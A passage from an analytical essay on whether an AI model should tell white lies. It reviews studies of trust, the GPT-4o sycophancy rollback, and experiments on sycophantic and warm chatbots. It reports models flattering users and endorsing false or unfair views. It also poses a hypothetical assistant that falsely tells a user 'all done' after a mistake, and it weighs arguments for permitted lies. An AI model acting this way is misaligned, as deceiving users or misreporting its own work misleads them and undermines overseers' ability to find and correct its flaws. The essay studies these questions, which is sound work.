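In the earlier example, each white lie did 0.5 units of net good, not counting damage to trust, and the damage was *cN*². Suppose the damage is only a quarter as large, so that *c* is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸.

| White lies (*N*) | Net good before damage to trust | Damage to trust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.6 | about +2,499 |
| 10 million | 5 million | 2.5 million | +2.5 million |
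| 20 million | 10 million | 10 million | 0 |
| 40 million | 20 million | 40 million | −20 million |

The conclusion depends on the assumption that the damage grows with the square of the number of lies. One way to justify this is to suppose that one in every 100 of the assistant's statements is a white lie and that one white lie in 1,000 becomes public. Suppose also that each public lie lowers the value of every statement the assistant makes by 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ units. An assistant that tells 10 million white lies then makes a billion statements, and 10,000 of its lies become public. Each public lie does 250 units of damage, for a total of 2.5 million. If the assistant becomes four times as popular, four times as many lies become public and each one affects four times as many statements, so the damage is sixteen times as large. This gives the 40 million in the last row.

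This is a strong version of the scale argument. At a billion statements, the average white lie does a quarter of a unit of damage to trust, so it is still worth telling. At 4 billion, the same lie does one unit of damage, and the assistant should stop telling such lies altogether.

But the example assumes that news of every public lie reaches every user. If each poet who discovers a lie keeps it to himself, only he trusts the assistant less, and the damage per lie stays the same however many users there are.

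It also assumes that the ten-thousandth public lie does as much damage as the first, which is hard to believe. People who already know that the assistant flatters poets learn little from another example. They eventually learn roughly how often it lies, and a rate of one statement in 100 is the same whether the assistant has a thousand users or a billion. So the loss per statement should level off. If it levels off at 0.004 units, each white lie does 0.4 units of damage, and the lies remain worth telling at any scale. If it levels off at 0.01 units, each lie does a full unit of damage once the practice is well known.

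A person who told white lies at the same rate as an AI assistant, and whose friends all knew it, might lose as much trust per statement as the assistant would. Scale would then matter mainly because a popular assistant is more likely to be found out.

### One assistant or ten thousand friends

Even if nobody discovers the lies, it matters whether the mistakes come from one speaker or many. Suppose 10,000 people each tell 1,000 white lies, and each has a rule of thumb about when a white lie is safe. Half have good rules, which gain 3 units per lie, and half have bad rules, which lose 2. The good judges gain 15 million units and the bad judges lose 10 million, for a net gain of 5 million. If people's rules are independent of one another, the total will probably be close to that even if the split isn't exactly even.

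An assistant that tells all 10 million lies follows a single rule. If that rule is equally likely to be good or bad, the result is either a gain of 30 million or a loss of 20 million, and the average is still a gain of 5 million. Correlation, meaning that the assistant's judgements are right or wrong together, makes both much larger losses and much larger gains possible.

Scale favours a strict rule only if the losses are harder to reverse than the gains. In one respect they are easier to reverse, because a developer can correct an assistant everywhere at once, while 5,000 flatterers would each have to learn from their own mistakes. If the developer notices a bad rule after a million lies and stops, the loss is 2 million instead of 20 million, and the average of the good and bad outcomes rises to a gain of 14 million. But if those first million lies also do 40 million units of irreversible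 damage to trust, the average becomes a loss of 6 million, and it would have been better never to start.

People may also take a long time to notice a bad rule, since those who have just heard something nice seldom complain. Anthropic has a similar worry about its models in general, that a version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views, and it wants people to be able to correct such problems before they spread. It usually prefers good judgement to strict rules, but it thinks clear rules make most sense when errors would do serious harm, when individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. A misjudged compliment about a birthday poem does little harm by itself, but the case for a rule is stronger if such compliments do lasting damage to trust.

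### Can a liar win trust back?

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, studied how trust recovers after someone abuses it. In each of seven rounds, 262 participants got $6, which they could keep or pass to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The partner, who was fictitious, returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Participants learned of his choice even in rounds when they had kept their money.

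Half of the participants also got false promises before the first two rounds, beginning with "If you pass to me I'll return $12 to you." Among people who got no further messages, those who hadn't heard the false promises came to trust the partner again once he behaved well. Those who had heard them stayed more suspicious. In the researchers' statistical model, they were 36 percentage points less likely to pass the money by the sixth round, and the projected long-run gap was 37 points.

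Before the third round, some participants received a new promise from their partner to always return $9. The promise immediately raised the chance of passing by 58 percentage points if the partner hadn't lied before, but by only about 7 if he had. An apology made no clear difference. These results suggest that a developer who lets an assistant flatter people for a while can't count on restoring their trust by announcing that it has stopped.

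However, these lies were very different from white lies, because the partner lied to take people's money and succeeded. In the first two rounds, participants who heard the false promises earned an average of $1.60 per round, compared with $3.10 for those who got no messages. Their larger losses may explain some of the lasting distrust. The partner was also an anonymous stranger with no earlier record of good behaviour.

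Broader evidence suggests that people lose trust more easily than they gain it. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) found that bad events related to nuclear energy changed people's reported trust much more than good ones. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same imbalance when they surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. But bad news may not damage everyone's trust equally. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) describes two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which the effect of news depended on people's existing trust as well as on whether the news was good or bad.

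Slovic's principle doesn't justify the square in the formula. Even if one discovered lie destroys as much trust as 50 accurate answers build, the second lie may do exactly as much damage as the first. The total damage would then rise steeply, but only in proportion to the number of lies. The principle does imply that the damage is larger and slower to repair, which helps the argument from correlation, but it also applies to a friend who lies.

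### Do people trust kind liars?

*Prosocial lies* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2015) tests whether well-meant lies damage trust at all. Levine and Schweitzer argue that earlier research, including Schweitzer's own, confused the effects of lying with those of selfishness. They used a version of the money game from their 2014 experiments, in which a sender could lie about a coin toss and give up 25 cents to get a partner a dollar. Participants then played a trust game with the sender. They could keep a small sum or pass it to the sender. If they passed it, the sum grew, and the sender could return half or keep everything. Passing the money is a sign of benevolence-based trust, because it exposes people to exploitation.

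In the first study, 121 people had just been the sender's partners. Of those told a helpful lie, 56% passed the money, compared with 32% of those told a selfish truth. Gratitude doesn't explain this, because the pattern was the same among 257 people who had only learned how the sender treated somebody else (39% against 21%). The effect also appeared when the lie cost the sender nothing. In a study of 293 people, the lie either made no difference to the sender's earnings or raised them by 25 cents, and 63% trusted the liar, compared with 37% for the truth-teller. So helpful lies might still increase trust when a developer has a commercial interest in pleasing its users, as long as the users benefit.

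This is good evidence against the idea that any lie destroys trust. But Levine and Schweitzer then tested kindness and lying separately. They told 312 people about a sender who had been either generous or selfish, and had either lied or told the truth. 48% of participants gave the money to the generous liar and 47% gave it to the generous truth-teller, while 24% gave it to the selfish liar and 26% to the selfish truth-teller. In a larger study, with 974 people, 69% trusted a generous sender, 25% trusted a selfish one and 47% trusted a sender whose decision they didn't know.

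The trust came from kindness, and lying added almost nothing to it. This weakens the objection that a reputation for kindness will make up for the credibility an assistant loses by lying. An assistant that points out the best line in a bad poem and explains how to improve the rest is also being kind, and it may earn the same reputation without lying. A white lie has an advantage only when no honest reply would seem kind.

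### Would you take a kind liar's word?

In their last study, Levine and Schweitzer also measured integrity-based trust. Each of the 457 participants learned what one sender had done in four rounds of the money game. One sender had told four lies, each of which got the partner a dollar instead of 25 cents. The other had told the truth all four times, even in the two rounds where a lie would have made both players better off. Some participants then played the trust game with the sender they had learned about, while others played a new game called Rely-or-Verify.

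In Rely-or-Verify, the sender knows whether the amount of money in a jar of coins is odd or even and sends the participant a true or false message about it. A participant who relies on the message gets $1.50 if it is true and nothing if it is false. A participant who pays 50 cents to check it is left with $1 either way. To maximise her average winnings, a participant should therefore rely on the message if she thinks it has more than a two-in-three chance of being true. The sender has a reason to lie, because a false message earns him $1.50 if the participant believes it, while a true one earns him 75 cents. If the participant catches the lie, he gets nothing.

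| What the sender did earlier | Participants who passed the money in the trust game | Participants who relied on the message about the jar |
|---|---|---|
| Told four helpful lies | 57% | 37% |
| Told the truth four times | 40% | 57% |

People were more willing to trust the kind liar with their money but less willing to believe what the liar said. In Chicago Booth's *A ‘Good’ Lie Can Increase Trust*, Levine concludes that every lie, kind or selfish, does some harm to integrity-based trust.

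That may overstate the harm. In a pilot study, people who knew nothing about the sender relied on the message 31% of the time. People relied on the kind liar's message 37% of the time, which was not significantly different, so the lies did not clearly make people more suspicious than they would have been of a stranger. The liar mainly missed out on the extra trust that the honest sender earned. The comparison is rough because the pilot took place in person and the main study online. Still, losing that extra trust would be serious for someone asking about a mole, since few people would want to rely on a stranger's opinion.

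All four of the earlier lies had helped the listener, whereas a false message about the jar could only hurt the person who relied on it. A sender who lied only out of kindness would have told the truth about the jar, but many participants evidently weren't prepared to count on that. They had good reason to be careful, since four decisions aren't much to go on and this time the sender could profit by lying. Still, their caution is a small example of distrust spreading from harmless lies to harmful ones.

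### Which kind of trust do people need from an AI?

People need both benevolence-based and integrity-based trust. Levine and Schweitzer say that lending someone money, sharing sensitive information and turning to someone for emotional support depend on benevolence-based trust. Users make decisions like these when they tell an assistant about their marriage or give it access to their bank account. People need integrity-based trust to rely on advice or information, which make up much of what they want from an assistant.

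Trust in an assistant's kindness can also weaken trust in what it says. Suppose the woman with the mole knows that the assistant is kind and that it tells white lies. If it says that the mole looks harmless, its kindness gives her a reason to wonder whether it is trying to spare her, especially if she sounds frightened. Good news from an assistant that never lies to comfort people is more comforting because she doesn't have this reason to doubt it.

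People may not always see the lie as kind. Participants in these experiments knew who gained from each lie, while users of an AI assistant have to guess. Levine and Schweitzer cite Wang and Murnighan (2013), who found that some well-meant lies, such as one told to a medical patient, can seem not very kind and harm trust. A user who discovers that an assistant's praise for her business plan was a lie may think that the company wanted to keep her as a subscriber.

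Honesty matters most when an assistant describes its own conduct. Suppose a user asks it to send an invitation to forty guests, and it accidentally leaves out her sister. If it answers "Yes, all done" when she asks whether everything went well, she loses the chance to correct the mistake, though she is spared some worry that evening. The answer might seem like a white lie if the assistant wrongly judged the mistake to be minor. If she knew the assistant told such lies, she would have to check its work herself, much as 63% of participants paid to check the kind liar's message, compared with 43% for the honest sender.

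Developers are in the same position as this user, with much more at stake. Anthropic wants people to be able to find and correct flaws in its models, and a model's own account of what it did is one source of evidence about those flaws. Developers can check that account against other records, but this takes time, and if a model softened bad news, its account would be least reliable when something had gone wrong.

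An objector can accept all of this and still defend the birthday compliment. The assistant could tell white lies only about poems and haircuts, and be completely honest about moles, money and its own mistakes. But for this to preserve trust, users would have to believe that the assistant didn't lie about anything else.

### Knowing where the lies stop

People already manage this with their friends. A woman may know that her friend would praise any haircut and still believe him when he says her brakes sound dangerous. Levine tells a similar story about her own wedding. Her grandfather wanted to invite friends of his whom she didn't know. Her mother told her they wouldn't be invited, then secretly sent them photocopied invitations. Levine found out when gifts arrived from strangers, and she was amused rather than angry. She doesn't say whether she trusted her mother less afterwards, but it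 would be surprising if she had begun to doubt what her mother told her about her health.

This is a strong reply to the shared-trust argument. In the formula, every public lie lowered the value of every statement the assistant made. Suppose instead that only one statement in 50 is a compliment, and that people who hear about the white lies stop believing the compliments but still believe everything else. The damage is then a fiftieth as large, and the break-even point rises from 20 million white lies to a billion. The damage still grows with the square of the number of lies, but the assistant could become fifty times as popular before the damage exceeded the benefits.

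In the experiment with warning labels, a banner about flattery lowered people's trust in the chatbot only slightly, which is some evidence that distrust may be limited. But it may also mean that people were slow to react to a real problem.

It usually takes years to learn what a friend won't lie about. The woman has seen her friend deliver bad news, knows what he wants from her and can ask other people about him. Users may have talked to an assistant for just as long, but a new version can replace it overnight, and they can't assume the new one has the same limits. A published list of exceptions might help, if people read and believed it.

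It may also be harder to confine white lies to small matters in a model than in a person. Anthropic says that training even narrow behavior into Claude often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who it is. Its example is a rule always to recommend professional help when people discuss emotional topics, which might teach Claude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping people. If this is right, training a model to tell poets what they want to hear could affect what it tells patients. Users who learned how it treated the poets would then have a reason to trust its medical advice less. Anthropic presents this as its current understanding and does not discuss white lies when making the point, so it is uncertain how far the effects of such training would spread.

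An experiment could test how far users' distrust spreads. Researchers could let people discover that an assistant had told them a white lie about a poem, then give them its answer to an unrelated medical question and the option of paying to check it. If they checked no more often than people who had received an honest, tactful reply about the poem, their distrust would seem not to have spread to medical answers. Another group could learn of a white lie the assistant had told someone else, because the square in the formula depends on people losing trust over such lies too.

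## What have comforting chatbots done for their users?

Most of the evidence on comfort so far comes from diary studies and money games in which people lied to each other. Studies of warm, agreeable chatbots are more relevant, but most examine either sycophancy, which includes taking a user's side in a serious quarrel, or warmth, which need not involve saying anything false. Few examine white lies.

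Suppose a man skips his sister's birthday dinner to watch football and tells an assistant that she is overreacting. The assistant could say "That sounds like a painful argument", which is warm and true. It could say "You did nothing wrong" while believing that he did. Or it could mistakenly believe he was right and tell him so. Only the second reply is a lie, and his sister wouldn't consider it a white lie. A typical experiment compares a chatbot that gives all three kinds of reply with one that gives none of them, so we can't attribute any comfort or harm it finds to lying alone.

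### The GPT-4o episode

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it much more flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday night OpenAI was changing the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

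The update included several changes, among them a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before the launch, a few users tried the new version and seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it based on the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

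A thumbs-up records how someone feels just after reading a reply, not whether the poet went on to pay for five hundred copies. So the fact that people liked the flattering version doesn't prove that it did them good. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". Even at first, the flattery didn't comfort everybody. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports that OpenAI also acknowledged that sycophantic conversations can be unsettling and even distressing.

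The episode is also relevant to the comparison between one assistant and ten thousand friends. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time, and a single mistake spread through the service in two days. OpenAI corrected it nearly as fast, partly because the flattery was so obvious. The company did not test specifically for sycophancy before launches, so an update that only made the model slightly too kind about poems might have stayed in place for months.

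In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back after some users were distressed at losing it. Defenders of comforting chatbots can say that these users valued its support, and critics can say that they had become dependent on it. The distress fits both explanations, because people can miss something whether it was helping or harming them. To tell which is right, we would need to know how these users were doing before the removal and how they would have been doing after some months without GPT-4o.

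It is also unclear how much false praise had to do with it. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update months earlier and gone back to a version it described as more balanced. Users may have missed the model's warmth, or simply its familiar way of talking. They might have missed an honest model as much after confiding in it for a year.

Still, the episode suggests that if users come to rely on an assistant's white lies, a developer who later decides the lies were a mistake will hurt those users by ending the lies. This harm is missing from the arithmetic, and it is a reason to be cautious about introducing white lies.

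### Who pays when a chatbot takes your side?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on sycophancy, published in *Science* in March 2026 as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. Some test questions came from a Reddit forum where strangers judge each other's disputes. When the forum had agreed that the person asking was in the wrong, the models still took that person's side 51% of the time.

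In an example from The Decoder, someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer explained that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. Neither remark is clearly false, but together they hide that somebody else had to take down the rubbish.

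Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. In two experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In a third, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed participants' answers on seven-point scales.

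| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Among those who had received the honest disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

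Much of this harm falls on someone who never spoke to the chatbot. The man who skipped the dinner feels better, but his sister doesn't get her apology. In the earlier formula, *h* included only harm to the person who hears the lie. If *t* is the average harm to everyone else, the total becomes *N*(*b* − *h* − *t*). In the favourable example, where *b* was 2 and *h* was 1.5, the lies do more harm than good if *t* is above 0.5.

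For birthday poems, *t* is probably close to zero, and it could be negative if the lie cheers the poet up and makes them better company. But people often ask for reassurance about how they have treated somebody else, and a reassuring lie can then harm that person too. Since *t* doesn't depend on *N* either, it counts equally against a friend who tells the man the same lie.

In the experiment that compared warm and neutral tones, one group read replies that were both warm and honest. Whether people thought they were in the right, and whether they were willing to make amends, depended on whether the reply endorsed what they had done, and tone made no significant difference. This suggests that a friendly manner did little harm by itself, which supports the distinction between warmth and endorsement that honest tact relies on.

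Participants trusted the sycophantic replies more and said they would be more likely to return to their source. In the Rely-or-Verify game, kind liars lost credibility compared with honest senders, but players in that game knew who had lied, whereas nobody told these participants that the chatbot was flattering them. The sycophantic replies' advantage also seems to have depended partly on tone. The coefficients suggest that when the replies were warm, people trusted the integrity of the honest one almost as much as that of the sycophantic one. The evidence for this effect of tone was borderline, but if it is real, an honest assistant can recover a good deal of trust by being friendly.

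This evidence doesn't show how much comfort honest warmth gives. Cheng and colleagues asked people about the quality of the replies and about trust, not about how they felt, and didn't follow anyone afterwards. People who received honest replies were also told that they were in the wrong, and a kind adviser might have begun more gently. The researchers considered a neutral comparison, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. An assistant that declines to take a side in order to avoid both lying and hurting people may therefore still mislead them.

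### Three weeks of feeling understood

A series of five studies measures comfort more directly. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 391 people discuss a personal situation with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one. Both chatbots had the same instructions about tone, but only the sycophantic one affirmed the user's views. People rated it 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for esteem support (recognising someone's strengths). They found the two chatbots about equally informative.

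By the usual standards of psychology, these are medium-sized effects, and they are good evidence that agreement comforts people. But they probably exaggerate the extra comfort that a white lie gives, because the comparison is with an honest assistant that has lost much of its tact. The researchers used a second step to remove any validating or affirming language from the neutral chatbot's replies, so it could hardly have told the poet that the line about his grandmother's hands was good, even though that was true.

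In the longest of the studies, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged the user's views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics on which the user's plans might be unwise, so that agreement could do some harm.

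Throughout the three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations than people with the neutral one, and they increasingly felt that their chatbot understood them. This is some evidence against the worry that users quickly learn to discount praise, although nobody had told these participants the chatbot's policy.

The benefits are hard to find outside the conversations. People who used the sycophantic chatbot had no better general emotional well-being than people who used either of the other chatbots. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent about as much time with other people.

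Ibrahim and colleagues point out that small effects like this can add up across hundreds of millions of users, but so can the comfort that the same experiment found. We can't subtract one from the other, because feeling better after a chat and being satisfied with one's friends are on different scales. The study's closest measure of a net effect is emotional well-being, which showed no clear difference in either direction.

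It is also doubtful that dishonesty caused the drop in satisfaction. People in the neutral group rated other people 0.56 points higher than the chatbot at understanding them. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and the researchers' analysis suggests that this narrower gap explains much of the drop. Friends may have seemed less understanding because users felt the chatbot understood them nearly as well. An honest assistant that understood its users very well could have the same effect, and Ibrahim and colleagues raise a similar worry about assistants that remember everything about a user. So the better honest tact replaces the comfort of white lies, the more it may lower satisfaction in the same way.

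The results on overconfidence are mixed. Hedrih described experiments in which sycophantic chatbots inflated people's opinion of themselves compared with the average person. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such effect after three weeks, and only a weak tendency for people to rate themselves above those they knew. But Cheng's participants became much surer that they were right about a particular quarrel. Perhaps agreement changes what people think about the topic more than what they think about themselves. If so, a poet who is told his poem is lovely may overrate that poem without overrating his talent.

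In the last study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one to continue with. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, not that it gave more useful advice. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed extra sycophancy less, but their participants were making decisions about things like investments, where useful advice presumably mattered more than feeling understood. Even among people discussing their private lives, nearly half preferred something else, so a developer who adopted white lies to please users would be imposing them on many who don't like them.

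### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

If comforting chatbots relieved loneliness, that would be a large benefit to set against the harms. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an often-cited trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation.

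On average, people ended the trial slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. Everyone had a chatbot, so either change could have come from the time of year instead. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end. Heavy use may be bad for people, or people who are becoming lonelier may talk to chatbots more.

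Fang and colleagues did not vary how honest the chatbot was, but they did measure how often it validated users' feelings. The text version did so in about 15% of its messages, compared with 11% for the more expressive voice and 9% for the plainer one. Yet after the researchers adjusted for time spent, people who used text were slightly lonelier and more dependent than people who used either voice. Text and speech differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that validation is harmful, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that more validation makes people less lonely.

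In a more recent trial, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the others for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. Two weeks after the trial ended, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered the follow-up survey. Their emotional state and general well-being did not clearly change.

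Comfort had little to do with this result, since most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some people in the two-week group said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked an AI system, so even a practical question, such as how to fix a spreadsheet, could lead them to talk to someone.

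So an assistant can make people lonelier without flattering them. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a perfectly honest assistant that was good at spreadsheets would make its users just as lonely as a comforting one. Critics of white lies sometimes count loneliness among the harms of comforting chatbots, but to count it against white lies, they would have to show that the lies add to it.

### Can developers train for warmth without losing accuracy?

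The case for honest tact assumes a developer can build an assistant that is both kind and accurate. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 replies from real chatbot conversations in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained five models on the warmer replies and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

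The warmer models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average, though the paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. The gap was 11.9 points when users said they were sad. In one example, a user who is feeling down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warmer one sympathises and tells him he is right. Training three of the models on blunt versions of the same replies left their error rates about the same or lower. This suggests that the warmth, not the extra training, caused most of the added errors.

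These errors don't help the objector much. The study had no human users, so it didn't measure comfort, but a sad person probably gets little comfort from hearing that the Earth is flat. The errors are also a problem for defenders of strict honesty, because the best honest reply a developer can reliably produce may be colder than the best one we can imagine. In the poem example, if the tactful reply gives only 3 units of pleasure instead of 4, the extra comfort of the lie rises from 2 to 3.

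But the training method was simple and didn't reward the models for accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training models on examples of warm disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. They consider it an open question whether this would work. The models they used also date from 2024, and newer ones may combine warmth and accuracy better. Cheng and colleagues gave their participants replies that were both friendly and disapproving, so a single reply can be both, though it is difficult to get a model to do this every time.

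### The missing experiment

To learn how much a white lie adds, we would have to compare equally warm replies with and without the false statement, then see how people were doing some time later. The table shows how close each study comes to this design.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Both warm and honest? | Did they measure comfort? | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, imagined conflict | Support or disapproval, in a warm or neutral tone | Yes, but openly disapproving | No | None |
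| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week study | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no chatbot | No, affirming language removed | Yes | Three weeks |
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and different topics | Honesty not varied | Only loneliness | Four weeks |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | Honesty not varied | Loneliness and mood | Two weeks after the trial |
| Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, warmth training | Warmer, blunter and original models | No, errors rose with warmth | No | None |

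A better experiment could use real poems. Researchers would invite people to submit a poem they had written and have independent judges pick out the weak ones. Each person who wrote a weak poem would then get one of two replies, identical except for one sentence. Both would praise the best line and explain why it worked. One would add "The whole poem is lovely as it is", and the other "The rest isn't as strong yet, and more details like that one would help". Before the experiment, other people would rate the replies with that sentence hidden, to check that the rest was equally warm. A third group could get the reply without either verdict, to show how much of the comfort comes from the friendly words around it.

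The researchers would ask the poets how they felt immediately, a week later and three months later. They would also ask what the poets thought the assistant's opinion was, to find out who had mistaken the tactful reply for a compliment. Finally, they would record what the poets did next, such as revising the poem, entering a competition or paying for copies, and whether this affected anyone else.

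Measuring the comfort would be fairly easy. By the usual statistical standards, which allow a 20% chance of missing a real effect, a study needs about 400 people per group to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations and about 1,600 per group to detect one of 0.1. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study was already about as large as the smaller of these designs requires.

Rare losses are much harder to measure. The break-even point in the original example was one serious loss in every 75 lies. If the true rate were 1 in 100, researchers would need about 8,600 people who had heard the lie to be reasonably sure of showing that the rate was below 1 in 75. They would also face an ethical problem, because a responsible researcher would tell a poet the truth before he paid the printer, and those payments are the losses they need to count.

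Developers could get some of this information without telling anyone a new lie. Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI gave the more flattering model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. It could ask both groups, with their permission, what they did after the advice and praise they received. The update changed several things at once, so the answers wouldn't isolate the effect of white lies, but they would give a first idea of how often flattery leads to serious losses.

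## Could an AI be allowed only the white lies that do good?

Even if the average white lie does more good than harm, some lead to serious losses. A developer who could prevent those and keep the rest would do better than one who allowed them all. So the symmetry objection supports, at most, allowing the white lies that do good. That would require the developer, the user or the assistant to identify those lies in advance.

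### When do people accept being lied to?

The most developed answer comes from Emma Levine's *Community standards of deception* (2022), which argues that people think a lie is ethical when it prevents unnecessary harm. The truth does unnecessary harm when it causes pain but has little long-term value, for instance because the listener can't learn from it.

Chicago Booth's *Eight ways lying seen as moral* describes one of her experiments, in which a manager has a list of people to lay off within the month. An employee on the list drops in on a Friday afternoon and asks for news. Just under 23% of participants thought it was acceptable for the manager to lie. When the employee was getting married the next day, 52% did. The wedding makes the truth more painful but hardly less useful, since someone about to lose a job might want to spend less on the honeymoon.

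Levine identified eight situations in which most people accept a lie. They accept lies to someone who is emotionally fragile, near death or likely to be confused by the truth. They accept lies that help someone save face in public or concentrate on something important. They also accept lies about trivial things, matters of taste and things the listener can't control.

She also asked some participants to imagine telling the lie, some to imagine hearing it, and some to judge it from outside. Most people in each group accepted the lie when the truth would hurt a good deal at once and have little value later. This helps the objector, because speakers and listeners often disagreed in the earlier experiments on silence. One participant wanted friends to be honest about how they looked before a night out, while there was still time to change, but to lie once they were all at the bar.

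The table applies Levine's test to three cases.

| Case | Would the truth hurt? | Could the listener use it? | Does a lie pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grandmother asks whether her grandson likes the jumper she knitted, and he doesn't | Yes | A little, if she plans to knit another | Probably |
| A best man asks whether the dull wedding speech he gave yesterday was good | Yes | Hardly, unless he has another to give | Yes |
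| A founder asks whether her weak business plan is ready for investors | Yes | Yes, she can still change it or give it up | No |

An AI assistant rarely has to pretend to like a present. It is more likely to be asked by a man what it thinks of a necklace he has already given his wife, and whether the truth is useful to him depends on whether the shop will take the necklace back. The clearest case for a white lie is the best man who has already given his speech, but even he may be about to post it online, in which case criticism could still help him.

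The test compares a lie with the truth and leaves out honest tact. If the best man told one good story, the assistant can praise it and may not need to lie. Also, only 52% of participants accepted the lie to the employee.

A more serious difficulty is that people may judge a policy differently from a single lie. *Unconditional Honesty* (2023) notes that people tend to justify particular lies, especially those that seem to prevent harm, yet strongly endorse honesty as a policy across time and circumstances. A developer has to choose a policy, and people who would lie to the best man themselves might still not want an assistant that tells such lies.

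### Publishing the exceptions

A developer could use standards like Levine's to publish a list of permitted lies, a version of the tightly controlled exceptions that Evans and colleagues suggested. Users could rely on such a list only if the assistant was truthful about when it might lie. *Meta-Honesty* (Yudkowsky, 2018) proposes a code of this kind for people. They should be at least as honest as an unusually honest person and, when asked, should say frankly and accurately when they would lie. People who follow the code may lie to the Gestapo about the refugees in the attic, but they may not swear to a friend that they would never tell such a lie.

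Suppose the list lets an assistant falsely praise a poem when the poet has no time left to change it and no money at stake. If he asks whether it would ever lie to him about a poem, it must say yes and explain when. But five minutes before the reading, he may ask, "Is this one of those times?" A truthful yes would take away the comfort. Yudkowsky proposes answering only general questions about the honesty code and consistently declining to discuss the case at hand. The assistant would then have to decline even when it sincerely liked the poem, because otherwise its refusal would reveal the lie.

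Publishing the list limits the loss of trust in praise. A poet who knows the list and has two days left can take praise as sincere, which he couldn't do if the assistant praised every poem. But a poet with five minutes left, whom the exception was meant to comfort, learns nothing from "It's lovely" if he knows the list.

Yudkowsky concedes that a lie told under the code is "still deception", because even people who know the code well won't have it in mind every time. He therefore thinks a lie should be defensible even to someone who has never heard of the code, and insists that the code is not an excuse for lying.

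One of Yudkowsky's reasons for relaxing the rule against falsehood also applies poorly to AI systems. He thinks that never saying anything false takes quick verbal skill, and he is uncomfortable demanding it of people who can't instantly find a true answer to "How are you?". An AI assistant can usually find one that quickly. He still wants to say only what is literally true in most dilemmas less serious than hiding fugitives, so his code may leave little room for praising bad poems.

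Any list of permitted white lies also has to define what counts as a false statement. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, a reply to Yudkowsky, points out that words can be used in many ways depending on context. An assistant that called a poem "lovely" could claim it was praising the gesture rather than the writing.

Yudkowsky himself worries that people tend to disregard a rule once they know it has exceptions, and that they may simplify his code to "lying is fine if I would admit it when asked". But developers can put an assistant through thousands of invented conversations and compare when it lies with when it said it would, which nobody can do with a friend.

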